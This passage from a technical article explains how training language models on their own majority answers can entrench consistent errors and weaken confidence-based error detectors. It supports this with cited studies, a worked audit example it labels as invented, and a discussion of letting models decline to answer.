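| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.792 / 0.393 | 0.773 / 0.411 | 0.823 / 0.166 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 / 0.142 | 0.841 / 0.157 | 0.917 / 0.072 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 / 0.224 | 0.634 / 0.271 | 0.722 / 0.189 |
| High-school statistics | 0.577 / 0.382 | 0.547 / 0.406 | 0.597 / 0.338 |

C3 had the best AUROC and the lowest calibration error on all six benchmarks. Its lead was largest in calibration error on SimpleQA, and it barely helped on high-school statistics. Paraphrasing the prompt did slightly worse than repeating it, unlike in *Mapping from Meaning*. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model writing the paraphrases sometimes changed the prompt's meaning.

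They also sorted the questions by average C3 and average accuracy into four groups that roughly match the four kinds of answer in the Dutch example. Many of the statistics questions fall into their "biased" group, where models answer wrongly whatever the context and C3 doesn't reveal the errors.

Consistency training could make such cases more common. C3 adds irrelevant text to the prompt, and BCT and the activation-matching methods teach a model to ignore such text. A model trained this way should score well on C3 whether or not it knows the answer. For the same reason, paraphrase training should make paraphrase-based confidence a weaker sign of knowledge, and majority training should do the same for self-consistency.

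### The warning before and after training

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports the most direct test of this. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the model's own answers to 250 questions about five types of chart, using the majority answer from eight samples for each question. It then tested whether agreement across redrawn versions of a chart still separated right answers from wrong ones.

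On the types of chart used in training, the AUROC of this agreement fell in every run, by 0.014 to 0.124. On pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes, which the training left out, the AUROC rose by 0.009 to 0.100, but the model answered fewer questions correctly. Where the majority answer was wrong before training, notably on scatter plots, the model repeated its wrong answers more consistently afterward, though the size of this effect varied. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for semantic entropy, paraphrase-based confidence or C3 in a text-only model.

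By contrast, *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guard models, which judge whether a text is harmful, had up to 40% lower calibration error after being trained to give the same verdict on paraphrases. But a well-calibrated model's confidence may not show which answers are right. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time has zero calibration error, yet it is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

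*RESTRAIN* (2025) found that after a modified form of majority training, Qwen3-4B's answers were still less likely to be right when they had fewer votes, and the decline was almost linear. There is no measurement from before the training, so the relation may have weakened. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), raising the sampling temperature does not preserve disagreement among a model's answers, because it changes how quickly the model settles on its majority answer but not whether it does.

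Studies of ordinary fine-tuning suggest that the training targets matter. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on verified answers. Semantic entropy became a better detector for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, with its AUROC rising from 0.81 to 0.85–0.87. The researchers link such gains to more uniform answer lengths, which make differences in meaning easier to spot.

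*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their developers' instruction-trained versions. The instruction-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95, and 68.4% of these errors came out the same in ten more samples. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the instruction-trained ones. The 0.51 probably reflects the study's selection of confident errors, because Li and colleagues measured between 0.66 and 0.78 for three instruction-trained models on ordinary question sets.

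A trainer should therefore test a detector again after every round of training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that the quality of confidence scores can drop sharply from one pass through the training data to the next, and that it differs between random seeds. A score's meaning can even reverse without any change to the model's parameters. In Althoubi's experiments, answers that a model gave a higher probability were more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

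### Tests that keep some of their value

A tester can ask the question in a format that wasn't used in training, such as a true-or-false statement, another language or a blank to fill in. If the answer changes, the model has probably learned it only for certain phrasings. If the answer stays the same, it may still be wrong. Hejabi and colleagues' training also raised agreement on formats that it had left out, so successful training can stop a lucky answer from changing in those formats too.

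**Entailed and neighbouring questions.** A tester can check whether the model's other answers fit, such as whether it places the Australian capital inland after naming Canberra. A thorough misconception will also pass this test, because a model that takes Sydney for the capital can consistently place the capital on the coast. Questions about neighbouring cases can expose the misconception. If the model also gets the capitals of Canada and Turkey right, it isn't simply naming each country's largest city. The tester needs verified answers to these questions, but far fewer than the training would have needed.

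Where votes were close, retraining with other random seeds brings back the disagreement that consistency training removed. An answer that wins 79% of votes, like the favoured one in the 15-sample example, would win three new votes in a row about half the time ($0.79^3 \approx 0.49$) and ten in a row about 9% of the time, so a few runs will fail to expose many lucky answers. If the trainer has kept the original votes, their margins give similar information without retraining. Neither method shows whether the favoured answer is true.

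**The source of each target.** With a log of which training targets were verified and which were chosen by majority vote, we can tell apart answers that otherwise look the same. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 problems with each type of target. The share of samples that matched the majority rose much faster with voted targets and soon reached its limit. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% with voted targets and to 62.7% with verified ones, though the verified targets were the answers to the test problems.

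A second model can help detect errors that the first model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They therefore trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from a model's internal activations, and added a second probe that used another model's activations on the same answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to as much as 0.879. The second model is less useful if it shares the misconception or learned from the first model's answers.

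### Measuring belief inside the model

Some recent work examines how well a model's answer fits with the rest of what it accepts. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. They define the stability of a belief $P$ as

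$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x \text{ considered}}.$$

Here $x$ ranges over all the other statements that the model does not reject, and the threshold $t$ is the lowest probability among the statements it believes. If there are five such $x$, and the probability of $P$ stays above $t$ given each of four of them separately, then $\gamma$ is 0.8. A probe estimates the probabilities from the model's activations on sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$."

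Dies and colleagues tested 12 models on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. A belief's probability alone typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Among equally probable beliefs, the less stable ones shifted more on average when a user repeatedly challenged them in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

The same group's *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* tests stability by treating invented statements as true and counting how many true statements the model then stops accepting. Across 21 models, statements about made-up places, medicines and words generally caused more of these losses than statements from well-known fiction. When the researchers put the unfamiliar statements in the prompt, models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they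 had accepted before.

Such measures could reveal an answer that consistency training has reinforced without connecting it to anything else, since its probability would be high and its stability low. Nobody seems to have applied them before and after consistency training. They also measure only how firmly a model holds a belief, and a model can hold a false belief firmly. Probes that measure truth directly are less accurate on repeated mistakes but still useful. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC of Tan and colleagues' ordinary probe was 0.92 on varying errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones.

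### An audit of 1,000 questions

Suppose a developer trains a model on its own majority answers to a large set of questions, then looks up the right answers to 1,000 of them. The developer has the model's answers to two wordings of each question, a main one and an alternative, from before and after training, and scores only the answers to the main wording. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of answer | Before | After |
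|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 350 | 560 |
| Fragile and right | 200 | 40 |
| Stable and wrong | 150 | 340 |
| Fragile and wrong | 300 | 60 |

These counts give the following scores:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the main wording | 55% | 60% |
| Agreement rate | 50% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 35% | 56% |
| Share of wrong answers that the other wording contradicts | 67% | 15% |
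| Share of stable answers that are wrong | 30% | 38% |
| AUROC of disagreement between the wordings | 0.65 | 0.54 |

A report on the training would probably give the first three rows, which all improve. The model does make fewer mistakes, 400 instead of 450. But a user who asks a question in both wordings and trusts matching answers would accept 340 wrong answers after the training, up from 150 before it. Robust accuracy doesn't show this increase because it counts stable and fragile mistakes alike.

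The trainer can also follow each question through training. Suppose that, of the 340 stable mistakes, 135 were already stable mistakes before training, 150 were wrong but fragile, and 55 were right. Suppose also that 335 of the 560 stable right answers were stable and right from the start. Luck in the vote might explain the other 225, so the trainer should check their vote margins and ask their neighbouring questions first.

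An audit needs enough verified answers to detect such changes. The margin of error on the 34% figure for stable mistakes is about three percentage points with 1,000 questions, but it would be 13 points with 50.

### Letting the model decline

Where no answer has clear support, a trainer could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. If the original model in the audit had declined to answer whenever its two answers differed, it would have given 350 right answers and 150 wrong ones. The trained model answers everything and gets 600 right and 400 wrong, which is 250 more of each. Forcing agreement is therefore better than declining only if a right answer does more good than a wrong answer does harm.

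Some training methods already withhold targets in doubtful cases. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) uses a majority answer as a target only if the semantic entropy of the samples is low, and Hejabi and colleagues skip questions without a clear majority. But leaving a question out does not teach the model to decline it, and training on other questions may still make the model's answers to it unanimous. Using a target such as "I don't know" for every wording of the question would train the model to decline.

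In the audit, declining to answer would also give up the 200 fragile right answers, some of which the model may have known. It would not prevent the 150 mistakes that were stable from the start, because the model shows no uncertainty about them. Huang and colleagues tried five ways of catching confident errors without retraining, including prompts that urge caution and a limit on entropy. These removed at most about 8% of the errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers.

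Changing the training worked better. Direct preference optimisation widens the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one. Huang and colleagues limited this gap according to how uncertain the model is, which reduced confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with the ordinary method.

Li and colleagues trained models on several phrasings of each verified answer to teach them to vary their wording but keep the meaning. After this training, the models' wrong answers varied in meaning as well as wording, which made them easier to detect. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 before training, 0.80 after ordinary fine-tuning and up to 0.84 after training on varied phrasings.

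A trainer who wants the model to decline some questions has to choose them before consistency training, using the original model's votes. After the training, a question with an eight-to-seven vote looks the same as one with a unanimous vote.
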